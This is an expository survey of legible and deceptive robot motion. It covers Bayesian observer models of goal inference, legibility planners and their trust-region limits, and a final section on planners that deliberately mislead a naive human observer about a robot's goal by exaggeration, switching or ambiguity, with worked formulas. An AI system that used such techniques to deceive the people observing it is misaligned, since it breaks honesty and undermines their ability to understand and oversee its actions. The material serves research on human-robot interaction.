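# Legible and Deceptive Motion: One Model of the Observer, Used With Opposite Signs

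## How does an observer infer a goal from a movement?

A robot or other agent moving toward a goal can shape what an observer expects it to do. Motion is legible when an observer who has seen only the beginning quickly and confidently infers the agent's true goal, the one it will actually reach. It is deceptive when it leads the observer to believe that the agent is not going there, often by suggesting a decoy goal instead. Planning either kind of motion requires an observer model, which is the planner's model of how an observer will infer the agent's goal from its movements. The usual observer model in robotics grew out of research on how people, including infants, interpret others' actions.

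A robot arm reaches across a table that holds two bottles. A person sitting opposite means to pick up whichever bottle the robot leaves. A third of the way across, the hand has drifted to the right, and the person concludes that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. The drift alone doesn't prove this, since the arm could be badly calibrated or taking an indirect route to the left-hand bottle. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe goal inference as an inverse problem because many goals fit any one movement, and the observer can choose among them only by bringing in an outside assumption. They compare it to vision, where the brain tells bumps from hollows by assuming that light falls from above, and gets them wrong when the light comes from below. For movement, the main assumption is that the actor moves efficiently toward its goal.

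An observer can infer a goal from an action (what is this reach for?) or an action from a goal (if the hand is reaching for the right-hand bottle, how will it move?). Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, tied legibility to the first kind of inference and predictability to the second. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if told the goal, usually the most efficient path. They found that the two properties can conflict. A hand that moves straight toward its bottle is predictable, but for much of the reach the observer may be unable to tell which bottle it is heading for.

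### The expectation of efficiency

Developmental psychologists call this assumption the principle of rational action. Csibra and Gergely (1998) state in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal, given the physical constraints. Their evidence comes from infants who watched a cartoon of a small circle repeatedly jumping over a rectangle to approach a large circle, until they had grown used to it. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a new, straight route, and longer looking is the standard sign of surprise at that age. The babies had learned something closer to "this thing is getting to the big circle" than to "this thing jumps", so the jump no longer made sense to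 them once the obstacle was gone. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) had reported the original result for one-year-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*.

Efficiency here means more than a short path. *Teleological understanding of actions*, by Csibra and Gergely, reports that infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and that they accept a long detour if the short way means squeezing through a narrow opening. According to the same chapter, infants apply the principle to people, hands, puppets, robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen. An observer can therefore read a robot arm's reach as aimed at something without believing that the arm has a mind.

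Inverse planning formalizes this expectation. A planning model predicts which actions serve a given goal, and the observer applies Bayes' rule to the same model to infer the goal from the actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's guesses follow such a model. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three lettered goals and a wall that had a gap in some versions. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The experiment used 99 of these stimuli.

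A model in which the agent keeps one fixed goal correlated with people's average ratings at 0.82, and a model that let the goal change along the way reached 0.97. But a crude rule based only on which goal the last move pointed toward reached 0.96, so the overall fit does little to show that people run anything like a planner in reverse. Better evidence comes from a small set of trials where the latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. In some of these, the dot had gone around the wall although a gap offered a shorter way to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move rule rated them about equal. People evidently reasoned that an agent heading for B would have used the gap.

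Those trials favour inverse planning over the rule of thumb, but they count against the fixed-goal version of inverse planning. When the dot went around the wall and then turned toward B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still rated A more likely. In a second experiment, people judged in hindsight what the agent's goal had been at an earlier moment. The fixed-goal model's correlation with their judgments fell to 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the model with changeable goals. This matters because the robotics work adopted the fixed-goal version.

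### From a path to a probability

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the robot's version in full, which needs three quantities. The cost C assigns a number to every path, lower for paths the observer would consider more efficient. The remaining cost V_G(q) is the lowest cost of any path from a point q to the goal G. The prior P(G) is the probability the observer gives to G before the robot moves. The aim is to find the posterior, the probability the observer gives to a goal after seeing the robot move from its start S to its current position Q.

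Bayes' rule supplies the frame:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

To fill in the likelihood, the model needs a view of how probable any path is. It makes costly paths exponentially less probable, in proportion to exp(−C), so that the observer expects the best path without being dumbfounded by one that is slightly worse. The likelihood of the observed beginning, given G, is then the share of all paths from S to G that begin this way, each path weighted by its probability. Costs add up along a path, so the exponentials multiply, and the part already seen separates from the part still to come:

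P(path so far | G) ∝ exp(−C[path so far]) × (sum of exp(−C) over all ways on from Q to G) / (sum of exp(−C) over all ways from S to G)

Nobody wants to add up infinitely many paths in the middle of a reach. Dragan and Srinivasa use Laplace's method, which replaces each sum by its largest term, the one for the cheapest path, times a constant. If the cost is quadratic the constant is the same for every goal and drops out. What remains is the formula on which the rest of the subject builds:

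P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

The numerator scores the trip to G that begins with the robot's observed path, and the denominator scores the best trip to G from the start. The more wasteful the observed path would be as a way of reaching a goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

One term does less than it seems to. The cost already spent, C[path so far], is the same number whichever goal the observer is considering. It multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, and the factor vanishes when the observer rescales the scores to add up to one. This leaves

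P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

The exponent is the robot's progress, measured as how much its remaining cost to G has fallen since it set out. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) arrive at the same form for agents whose actions have partly random results, using a smoothed version of the remaining cost. They note that a planner can compute the prediction for every location in advance, because it depends only on where the agent started and where it is now.

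V_G(S) still captures most of the evidence from a detour. Suppose goal A is 14 steps from the start by way of the top of a wall, and goal B is 10 steps away through a gap. The agent takes 8 steps over the top and is now 6 steps from either goal. It has made 8 steps of progress toward A but only 4 toward B, and the four wasted steps count against B even though the two goals are now equally near. However, a loop that returns the agent to a point it has already passed leaves the posterior the same as it was at that point, however odd the loop looks to a person.

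If each step costs one unit and the priors are equal, those four steps make A about 55 times as likely as B. People in the maze experiment made far less extreme judgments. Savas and colleagues handle such differences with an efficiency parameter, a number that divides all the costs. A higher value means the observer expects less efficiency, so the same detour counts for less. In the limit, the observer expects no efficiency at all, so the movement carries no information about the goal and cannot mislead the observer about it.

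### Two bottles, worked out

For a hand moving freely over a table, Dragan and Srinivasa take the cost to be half the squared speed, summed over the duration of the movement. The cheapest path under this cost is a straight line at constant speed. If the hand has one unit of time to get there, the remaining cost is half the squared distance:

V_G(q) = ½ ‖G − q‖²

Put this into the progress term and multiply out the squares:

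V_G(S) − V_G(Q) = ½ (‖S‖² − ‖Q‖²) + (Q − S) · G

The first part does not contain G, so it is common to both bottles and cancels when the observer compares them. Write G_true for the bottle the robot will take and G_decoy for the other. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the true goal is then

log-odds = (Q − S) · (G_true − G_decoy) + log [P(G_true) / P(G_decoy)]

The dot product multiplies the hand's displacement so far by the vector from the decoy to the true goal, so only displacement along the line joining the two goals counts. If the bottles stand side by side, moving the hand to the right is evidence for the right-hand bottle, but moving it forward, which makes up most of the reach, is evidence for neither. Dragan and Srinivasa get the same result in *Generating Legible Motion* when they ask how to improve a path. With two goals, the direction that makes the true goal more probable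 runs from the other goal to the true one at every point on the path.

Suppose the bottles are two units apart, the hand starts opposite the midpoint, and the observer initially favours neither bottle. Halfway through a straight reach for the right-hand bottle, the hand has moved half a unit sideways, the log-odds are 1, and the posterior for that bottle is 0.73. When the hand arrives, the log-odds are 2 and the posterior is 0.88, so the model still leaves a 12 percent chance that the other bottle is the goal.

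The simple form never becomes certain, and it can even favor the wrong goal. If the true bottle is one unit from the starting point and the decoy is one unit farther along the same line, a hand that reaches the true bottle has made more progress, measured in squared distance, toward the decoy. The posterior for the true bottle is then only 0.27. This happens because the formula allows a full unit of time for whatever distance remains, at every moment of the reach. If the remaining cost took account of the time actually left, a last-instant dash to the decoy would have a very high cost, and the posterior for the true goal would climb to one. The closed form is therefore a sound guide to which way a sideways movement shifts the observer's inference, but a poor measure of how sure a person would be by the end of the reach.

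### What the model assumes about the watcher

The observer in these formulas has a fixed list of possible goals, and the true one is on it. The probabilities of those goals must add up to one however strange the path is, so a very roundabout path can still be excellent evidence for one goal if it would be an even worse route to the others. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, relax this by adding the hypothesis that the agent is doing something the observer has not thought of. This hypothesis has a small prior and treats every behaviour as equally likely. With it included, the same roundabout path shifts belief toward "I have misunderstood this machine", which is surely closer to what a person watching would think.

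The planner must also know the cost function by which the observer judges a movement efficient. Savas and colleagues call this a standard assumption, but it is shaky for robots with unfamiliar bodies. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for an object, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was too big and would knock over the neighbouring object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

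The inference also depends on the observer seeing the whole path and everything in its way. Otherwise, a hidden obstacle could also explain a detour. Csibra and Gergely report in their chapter that when one-year-olds see an agent jump on its way to a goal, with part of the scene hidden, they infer that there is a barrier behind the screen. They still attribute the same goal to the agent but revise their picture of the room. An adult with a poor view of the table could likewise infer a hidden obstacle from a swerving arm.

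Finally, the observer is naive, meaning that she assumes the agent moves efficiently and is not trying to influence anyone's beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues make a similar assumption about their human, who has expectations about the agent but none about its ability to model her. They do this partly for convenience, since the planner then does not have to reason about endlessly nested beliefs. They also point out that a human who knows the agent is modelling her may forgive an inefficient path because she takes it for an attempt to communicate, whereas an observer who suspects manipulation has reason to interpret the same path quite differently.

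## How does a robot move so that its goal is guessed early?

When a hand reaches straight for the right-hand bottle, the observer in the formula gives that bottle a probability of only 0.73 halfway through the reach. A robot could raise that probability by moving its hand further to the right early on, but the hand would then no longer take the path people expect to that bottle.

Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot makes its intentions clear by moving as expected. Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to explain how predictable motion differs from legible motion. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but fall back on old habits in a diary. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) states the difference more precisely using Bayes' rule. Predictable motion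 maximizes the likelihood, P(path | goal), while legible motion maximizes the posterior, P(goal | path). The two coincide when efficient motion toward the true goal would make no sense for any other goal. In a corridor with one destination at each end, for example, the robot's first efficient step reveals its goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether predictability and legibility conflict in practice, with 432 people recruited online. The videos showed a reach by a moving point, by the robot HERB or by a human with the head cropped out. Each of the three followed two paths, one that the formulas rate as more predictable and one that they rate as more legible. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points the earlier they were right. The legible paths averaged 6.75 points and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. Other participants,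 who knew the goal in advance, rated how closely each path matched what they had imagined, and the predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effects are small, each accounting for about 2 percent of the variation. The difference in ratings did not hold for HERB, since people had no shared idea of how such a robot would reach.

### Scoring a path and improving it

To plan legible motion, the robot needs a number that says how legible a path is. Dragan and Srinivasa take the posterior on the true goal at every moment of the movement and average it, giving early moments more weight:

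Legibility = ∫ P(G_true | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

Here T is the duration of the movement. The weight falls steadily to zero, so the first half of the movement accounts for three quarters of the score. A score of 1 would mean that the observer was certain of the true goal from the start.

In the two-bottle example, the straight reach scores 0.65. If the hand instead follows a curve that bows outward by half a unit at the midpoint, it is already level with the right-hand bottle halfway through the reach. The posterior at that moment rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and the score for the whole reach rises to 0.77. The curve adds 0.67 to the cost of the path. A bow twice as wide raises the score only to 0.84 and adds four times as much cost.

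The robot can find such a curve without any instruction to bow outward. The method, functional gradient ascent, starts from the straight path, stored as a list of waypoints. The algorithm works out how a small shift of each waypoint would change the score, moves the whole path a little in the direction that improves it, and repeats. For two bottles, the gradient at each waypoint is proportional to

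P × (1 − P) × f(t) × (G_true − G_decoy)

where P is the posterior on the true goal at that point and the last factor is the familiar direction from the other bottle to the true one. The factor P × (1 − P) is largest when the observer is evenly divided and shrinks as she becomes sure, and f(t) shrinks as time runs out. The pressure on the path is therefore strongest early, while the observer is still in doubt.

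Shifting each waypoint separately would leave the path jagged, and the two ends have to stay where they are. The update rule therefore smooths the change:

new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility

The constant η sets the step size. The matrix M comes from the curvature of the cost function, and multiplying by its inverse spreads each local shift along the rest of the path. After many rounds the path bulges to the right, because only sideways displacement changes the odds between the bottles in this scene. Animators call this exaggeration, one of the twelve principles of Disney animation, but here it follows from the score, and Dragan and Srinivasa did not program it in.

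The amount of exaggeration depends on the scene. The robot exaggerates more when the bottles are closer together. It also exaggerates more when the reach is shorter, because it could still switch to the other bottle with little extra motion. If there are three bottles in a row, the most legible reach for the middle one is straight, since leaning to either side suggests that a neighbouring bottle is the goal. With an obstacle on the table, the optimizer may bring the hand closer to it than people expect, to make the two goals easier to tell apart. The ascent may not find the best path, because its result can depend on the starting path, and the straight path is sometimes a poor place to begin.

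### When exaggeration goes too far

For two bottles and this cost function, the gradient stays positive at every finite distance, so swinging the hand further out always improves the score slightly. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that an optimizer left to run can produce arbitrarily unpredictable motion. This happens because the observer model includes a fixed list of goals but not the possibility that the robot is broken.

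Their remedy is to cap the cost of the path, C ≤ β. They call the permitted set of paths a trust region, because the observer model can be trusted there. While C is below β, the ascent proceeds as before. Once the path reaches the limit, the algorithm removes from each step the part that would raise the cost and corrects any overshoot, so that the path keeps improving along the boundary. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty λC from the legibility score, with λ adjusted to keep the path within the limit. The cap does not correct the observer model, and β cannot be calculated from the formula, so someone has to find it by showing paths to people.

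Dragan and Srinivasa did so with 320 online participants, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Each watched one slow, 28-second video of a point moving toward one of two goals and stopped it when they felt confident of the answer. Wrong answers again scored nothing, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. The path had seven versions, the straight one (β = 0) and six others with β doubling from 10 to 320. Every path with β of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the straight one, and the average score was highest at β = 40.

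The researchers had expected legibility to fall again beyond some point, but it did not fall significantly. With the most exaggerated path, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end. This may explain the result, because the measure then captured very little about how they interpreted the middle of the motion.

A follow-up with 90 people fixed the stopping time instead. Participants watched the first half of a path with β of 0, 40 or 320, predicted the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence, counted as negative when the prediction was wrong, was higher at 40 than at 0 or 320. Participants also rated how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal, and this belief was much stronger at 320 than at 40. This second finding is the firmer one. The p-value printed for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 is 0.45, which does not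 match the accompanying test statistic and is probably a misprint for 0.045. The value 40 means little outside this scene and cost function.

Exaggeration also wastes effort when the goal is already clear. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) built a system that switches between legible and efficient motion. Their robot learns its movements from demonstrations with a diffusion model, which generates a path by gradually refining random noise. Two small add-on networks steer the path, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before moving, the system draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another candidate goal falls inside the ellipse, the system uses the legible style. Otherwise, it uses the efficient one.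 They found that this made motion more legible in ambiguous scenes and kept it efficient elsewhere. However, they measured legibility by distance from the other goal, with early distance counting most. A hand that swings out absurdly far scores very well on that measure, so the result doesn't show whether the motion would cause the confusion that appeared at β = 320.

### Right for the wrong reason

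The naive observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently and that it is not trying to influence her. The legible planner violates both assumptions while relying on her to make them. When the hand swings out to the right, she infers that it is unlikely to be heading for the left-hand bottle, since that would waste so much effort. Her reasoning would be sound if the robot were only trying to reach its goal, but it took on the extra effort because she would reason this way. Dragan and Srinivasa come close to this point when they write that legibility does not match the observer's expectation but "manipulates it to convey intent".

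The legible planner therefore exploits the naive observer's error to lead her to the truth. She forms a true belief sooner than she would have from a straight reach, but it is true because a programmer entered the robot's actual goal as the one whose posterior the score averages, not because of anything in her own inference. A planner built to mislead her can exploit the same error.

The planner computes its score for an observer who doesn't know how the robot moves, and the participants in the trust-region studies were novices. But a colleague who has learned that the robot always bows toward its goal can treat the bow as a signal, like a car's indicator, and one could argue that she makes no error in doing so. She can even be more confident than the formula allows, because the same robot would have bowed the other way if its goal had been the other bottle. People who work beside a robot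 every day may well come to read it this way.

### Legible plans and policies

A robot that fetches things or assembles furniture reveals its goal through the order of its actions as well as the shape of its reach. The same approach works for these tasks if something replaces the path cost. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses plan length. Persiani and Hellström first presented the method in 2021 and posted this paper in October 2026. The method works with any task written in PDDL, a standard language that lists each available action with its preconditions and effects.

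For each candidate goal, an existing planning program finds the shortest plan and then the shortest plan that includes the actions seen so far. If these take 10 and 12 steps, the ratio is 0.83. The higher the ratio, the more probable the observer considers that goal. To choose a plan, the system generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. It scores every opening stretch of each plan by how close the observer is to certain of that goal, averages the scores, and subtracts a penalty γ for each step of the plan. In the tests every step carried equal weight, so this version does not favour early clarity the way T − t does.

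Persiani and Hellström ran the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. With no penalty on length, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest plans and 2.09 times as long. The averages hide large differences, as the results for an observer who sees every action show:

| Domain | Legibility relative to the shortest plan | Length relative to the shortest plan |
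|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In blocks-world and logistics, the system could keep raising the score by repeating loops of actions. This is the same runaway exaggeration seen in the reaching hand, and γ limits it here as β did there. A penalty of 0.1 brought the plans back to about the shortest length but also removed nearly all the gain in legibility. The observer in these tests was always a program, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether the score matches what people find legible.

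Some agents have no destination at all. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, a paper that first appeared in 2022, treat the thing to be conveyed as a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every situation. The agent models the observer as a copy of itself, who knows the candidate policies but not which one is in use. In reinforcement learning, an agent typically ranks its actions by a Q-value, an estimate of the reward that will follow in the long run. The legible agent adds a term to it:

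Q_leg = Q + α log P(true policy | situation, action)

An action loses value if it would be just as natural under another policy, and α sets how much. The agent doesn't need retraining, because this correction applies only when the agent chooses an action. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) describes a 7-by-7 grid with goals in three corners. An agent using the ordinary policies moved to a wall next to its goal and followed it. With the legible policies, the agent chose whichever wall did not also lead to another goal.

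The larger test used simulated tunnels scattered with coloured patches and obstacles. Each policy earned a point for every step on its own colour and lost ten for hitting an obstacle. As α rose from 0 to 5, the legibility measure rose from 0.30 to 0.51, mostly because the agent avoided the other colours, but the chance of getting through a tunnel without a collision fell from 0.99 to 0.87. The collisions were simulated, but they suggest that a legibility term can make motion less safe as well as slower, and that it needs a limit on risk as well as on effort. The observer was again a program, and it shared the agent's Q-values, so the test did not cover observers whose expectations differ from the agent's.

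### Does legibility help anyone get the job done?

Guessing a goal early is useful mainly if the observer can act on the guess. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested this with pairs of simulated agents. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to deal with a series of targets, and a follower had to infer it from the leader's actions. The legible leader's reward for each action was the probability that the action served the current target rather than another. It learned to maximize its long-run total reward while paired with a partner trained only on the task. They compared it with an ordinary leader, also trained only on the task.

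In the first task, the pair collected six food items on a grid, and both agents had to be present to pick up each one. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations per leader on each of seven grid sizes. The pair with the legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the grids, and the difference on the other two was about one step. The legible leader's follower identified the next item between half a step and a full step sooner on grids up to 8 by 8, and between 8 and 17 steps sooner on larger grids. Faria and colleagues describe the gain in inference as significant on every grid, although the p-value they report for the smallest one, 0.08, is above the usual threshold.

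In the second task, two hunters had to catch seven prey. On a 10-by-10 grid, the legible leader cut the average time from about 113 steps to 90. It made no difference to the time on the two larger grids, although on one of them the follower still identified the next prey sooner. Faria and colleagues suggest that on a large grid a direct approach leaves the prey less chance to cluster, which offsets the benefit of clearer signals. They also warn that transparency may give opponents time to organize. Their experiment doesn't test whether opponents would exploit the signals, because the prey made no inferences and just kept as far from the hunters as they could.

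Goyal and colleagues had 45 participants walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, where they had to get past a robot coming toward them. In four of the five versions tested, the robot's controller rewarded a high posterior on the robot's intent, with most weight on the next few moments. One version defined the intent as the end of the hallway the robot was heading for. Another defined it as the side on which the robot would pass, chosen at random and then held fixed. Two more adapted the side to the person's movement. The fifth version had no legibility term.

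Conveying the destination was of little use. On a nine-point scale, participants rated the competence of the robot that did so at 4.62, against 5.05 for the robot with no legibility term, which was not a significant difference. The two adaptive versions scored 5.66 and 5.75, significantly higher than all the others. Judging by their acceleration, people also walked more smoothly with all three versions that conveyed a passing side than with the destination version. A person in a corridor can already see which end the robot is heading for but still needs to know which way to step.

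However, when Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The question may have been a poor fit, since "where" suggests a destination. Or people may have adjusted to the robot's movements without forming any clear belief about its intent. In a second study, with 45 participants and an added distraction, legible motion still helped people walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

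## What does the same planner do when the sign is reversed?

A legible planner searches for the path on which a naive observer gives the true goal the highest probability. The same program can search for the path on which she gives it the lowest. The robot still ends up at the right-hand bottle, but on the way it moves as if it were reaching for the left-hand one.

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, planned motion of this kind a year after *Generating Legible Motion* appeared. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) gives the method in full. They have in mind games, sports such as squash and soccer, and physical therapy, where a robot might trick patients into pushing harder. Their planner solves

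minimize ∫ P(G_true | path up to t) dt

over all paths that lead from the start to the true goal. The posterior comes from the same formula as before, so the observer model still describes someone who expects efficient movement and suspects nothing.

The optimizer also stays the same, smoothing included, but it now moves the path downhill instead of uphill. For two bottles and the squared-speed cost, the push on each waypoint is proportional to

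P × (1 − P) × (G_decoy − G_true)

where P is again the posterior on the true goal. Apart from the time weight, this is the legible planner's push with the last factor turned around. Halfway along a straight reach, where P is 0.73, the two planners push the hand equally hard in opposite directions. After that they diverge a little. Moving the hand right makes the observer surer, so the legible planner's push fades. Moving it left first makes her less sure, so the deceptive planner's push grows until P has fallen to one half.

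The two scores differ slightly in how they weight time. Legibility counts early moments most, while the deceptive objective counts every moment equally. Equal weights suit a deceiver, who also gains from keeping the observer wrong late in the reach. Dragan and colleagues point out that abrupt changes of speed or direction could help to deceive, but the optimizer tends to smooth them out.

They also ran the planner on HERB's seven-joint right arm. Planning took less than a second for both deceptive and predictable reaches. They kept the arm clear of obstacles by limiting an obstacle penalty, using the same mathematics that had limited effort in the legible planner.

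### Two routes to the same path

Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a doctoral thesis, calls this behaviour "the opposite of legibility" and notes that with two goals it amounts to minimizing the legibility score. The proof is short. If there are only two candidate goals, the observer's probabilities for them add up to one at every moment:

P(G_true | path up to t) + P(G_decoy | path up to t) = 1

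Multiply both sides by any weight f(t) and integrate over the movement:

∫ P(G_true | path up to t) f(t) dt + ∫ P(G_decoy | path up to t) f(t) dt = ∫ f(t) dt

The right-hand side is the same for every path, so any decrease in the first integral increases the second by the same amount. The path that minimizes belief in the true goal therefore also maximizes belief in the decoy.

A programmer can turn a legible planner into a deceptive one in two ways. Sign reversal negates the term that rewards correct inference. A label swap keeps the sign but sets the decoy as the goal to convey.

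| Planner | Where the path must end | Whose posterior the score averages | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | True goal | True goal | + |
| After sign reversal | True goal | True goal | − |
| After a label swap | True goal | Decoy | + |

The label swap deceives only because the endpoint in the first column stays the same. If the programmer also changes the endpoint to the decoy, the robot makes an honest, legible reach for the other bottle. The motion is also honest if the programmer keeps the endpoint but reverses the sign along with the label, because the planner then minimizes belief in the decoy.

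When there are two goals, the two changes produce the same gradient at every waypoint. An optimizer with the same starting path and weight will therefore go through the same intermediate paths and stop at the same final path, so nobody could tell from the motion alone which change the programmer had made.

The proof applies to any observer model whose probabilities for the two goals add up to one. It doesn't depend on the cost function, the expectation of efficiency or even Bayes' rule. Improvements to the observer model made for legibility can therefore be used for deception too. Dragan found that a reach planned for someone sitting across the table was not very legible to someone standing beside the robot. The remedy was to compute the cost from the path as that second observer sees it, which made the planner exaggerate in a different direction. With the sign reversed, the same correction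 would fit a deceptive reach to that observer's point of view.

Dragan also let the legible planner control the fingers. The hand closed further than necessary before grasping the smaller of two objects, and opened wider than necessary before grasping the larger one. A deceptive version would presumably shape the hand for the wrong object.

Reversing the sign is no longer equivalent to swapping the goal labels once the observer considers a third possibility. In the model of Sreedharan and colleagues, she may conclude that the robot is doing something she has not thought of. An erratic enough path could then make her think the robot is broken, which would lower her belief in the true goal without raising her belief in the decoy. That path would count as a success under sign reversal but not under a label swap.

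### One reach with each sign

A small example, made up for illustration and not taken from any of the papers, shows the size of the effect. It uses the two-bottle scene from before, now with coordinates. The hand starts at (0, 0), the true goal is the bottle at (1, 3) and the decoy is the bottle at (−1, 3). The observer initially favours neither. The reach takes one unit of time, and the hand moves forward at a steady rate, so y = 3t. Its sideways position is

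x(t) = t + a · sin(πt)

The number a sets how the path bows. With a = 0 the path is straight, with a = +1 it bows to the right, away from the decoy, and with a = −1 it bows to the left. All three paths end at the true bottle, because the sine is zero at t = 1.

The vector from the decoy to the true goal is (1, 3) − (−1, 3) = (2, 0), so the earlier formula gives

log-odds = (x, 3t) · (2, 0) = 2x

and the posterior on the true goal is

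P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

At the midpoint of the left-bowing path, x = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the log-odds are −1 and P = 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27. At the same moment, P is 0.73 on the straight path, as before. On the right-bowing path, x = 1.5, so the log-odds are 3 and P is 0.95.

The cost is half the squared speed, summed over the reach. The sideways speed is 1 + aπ · cos(πt) and the forward speed is 3. When the sideways speed is squared, the cross term 2aπ · cos(πt) averages to zero over the reach, and the squared cosine averages to one half. This gives

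C = ½ (1 + a²π²/2 + 9) = 5 + 2.47a²

The cost depends only on the square of a, so bowing left costs exactly as much as bowing right.

| | Bow to the right (a = +1) | Straight (a = 0) | Bow to the left (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the true goal at t = 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| At t = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| At t = 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| On arrival | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
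| Average over the reach | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Cost of the path | 7.47 | 5.00 | 7.47 |

The deceptive planner minimizes this average, so of these three paths it would choose the left bow. A planner that maximized the same average would choose the right bow. On the left bow, the observer considers the decoy more likely for almost the first three quarters of the reach. The two bows are equally efficient, but the left one is less convincing: belief in the decoy never rises above 0.75, because the hand has to come back to the true bottle.

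All three columns match on arrival because the posterior depends only on where the hand started and where it is now. In this model, a misled observer ends up exactly as sure of the true bottle as one who watched a straight reach, although a real person would probably remember the detour.

Like a legible planner, a deceptive one needs a limit on effort, because wider bows keep improving the score. Doubling the width of the left bow lowers the average belief to 0.24 and quadruples the added effort.

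The score also doesn't depend on why the robot takes a path. A robot that swings left to avoid a vase gets the same 0.43 as one programmed to deceive. Dragan and colleagues consider this useful because a robot can use the score to avoid misleading people by accident.

### Exaggeration, switching and ambiguity

Suggesting the wrong goal is only one way to hide the right one. To find out how people hide a goal, Dragan and colleagues asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot in eleven scenes. In the nine scenes with two goals, 67 percent of the six participants' paths exaggerated toward the other goal, 14 percent switched between suggesting one goal and suggesting the other, and about 5 percent kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible. Another 7 percent went to the other goal without exaggerating and then turned. The participants often changed strategy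 between scenes, and their comments show that they wanted to try something new, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what they thought would work best.

Dragan and colleagues wrote a formula for each of the three main strategies. For exaggeration the planner solves

maximize ∫ P(G_decoy | path up to t) dt

which is the label swap. With two goals, it is also what sign reversal produces. The resulting path leans toward the decoy, passes in front of it and curves over to the true goal, much like some of the paths that people drew.

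For switching, someone first has to write a schedule σ(t) that names the goal to convey at each moment:

maximize ∫ P(σ(t) | path up to t) dt

Under the default schedule, the robot tries to convey the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal in the second and fourth. With two goals, this is the legible planner with its sign flipping every quarter.

For ambiguity, the planner keeps the two probabilities as close together as it can:

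minimize ∫ | P(G_true | path up to t) − P(G_decoy | path up to t) | dt

Dragan and colleagues mention that a planner could also create ambiguity by maximizing the entropy of the observer's beliefs, a measure of how undecided she is. Neither sign reversal nor a label swap produces ambiguity. With two goals, if P is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, the difference between the goals' probabilities is 2P − 1, which is zero when P is one half. Sign reversal rewards the planner for pushing P below one half, toward zero. An ambiguous planner needs the same observer model but must optimize a different function of its output.

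If the hand moves straight up the middle of the table for three quarters of the reach and then crosses to the true bottle, the observer's belief in that bottle stays at exactly 0.5 until the hand turns. This path has a cost of 6.5, and the average belief in the true bottle is 0.55. A path of the same cost that bows to the left lowers the average to 0.49. A planner with its sign reversed would therefore choose the bow, although the observer learns less from the path up the middle.

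Dragan and colleagues compare the strategies with those in Barton Whaley's theory of human deception. Exaggeration is misdirection, or simulation, because it leads the observer to believe in a decoy goal. Ambiguity is concealment, or dissimulation, because she learns nothing about which goal is the true one, and they class switching as concealment too because it confuses her. In their model, exaggeration gives the observer the lowest belief in the true goal over the whole movement, and they take this as a reason it was popular among the people who drew paths.

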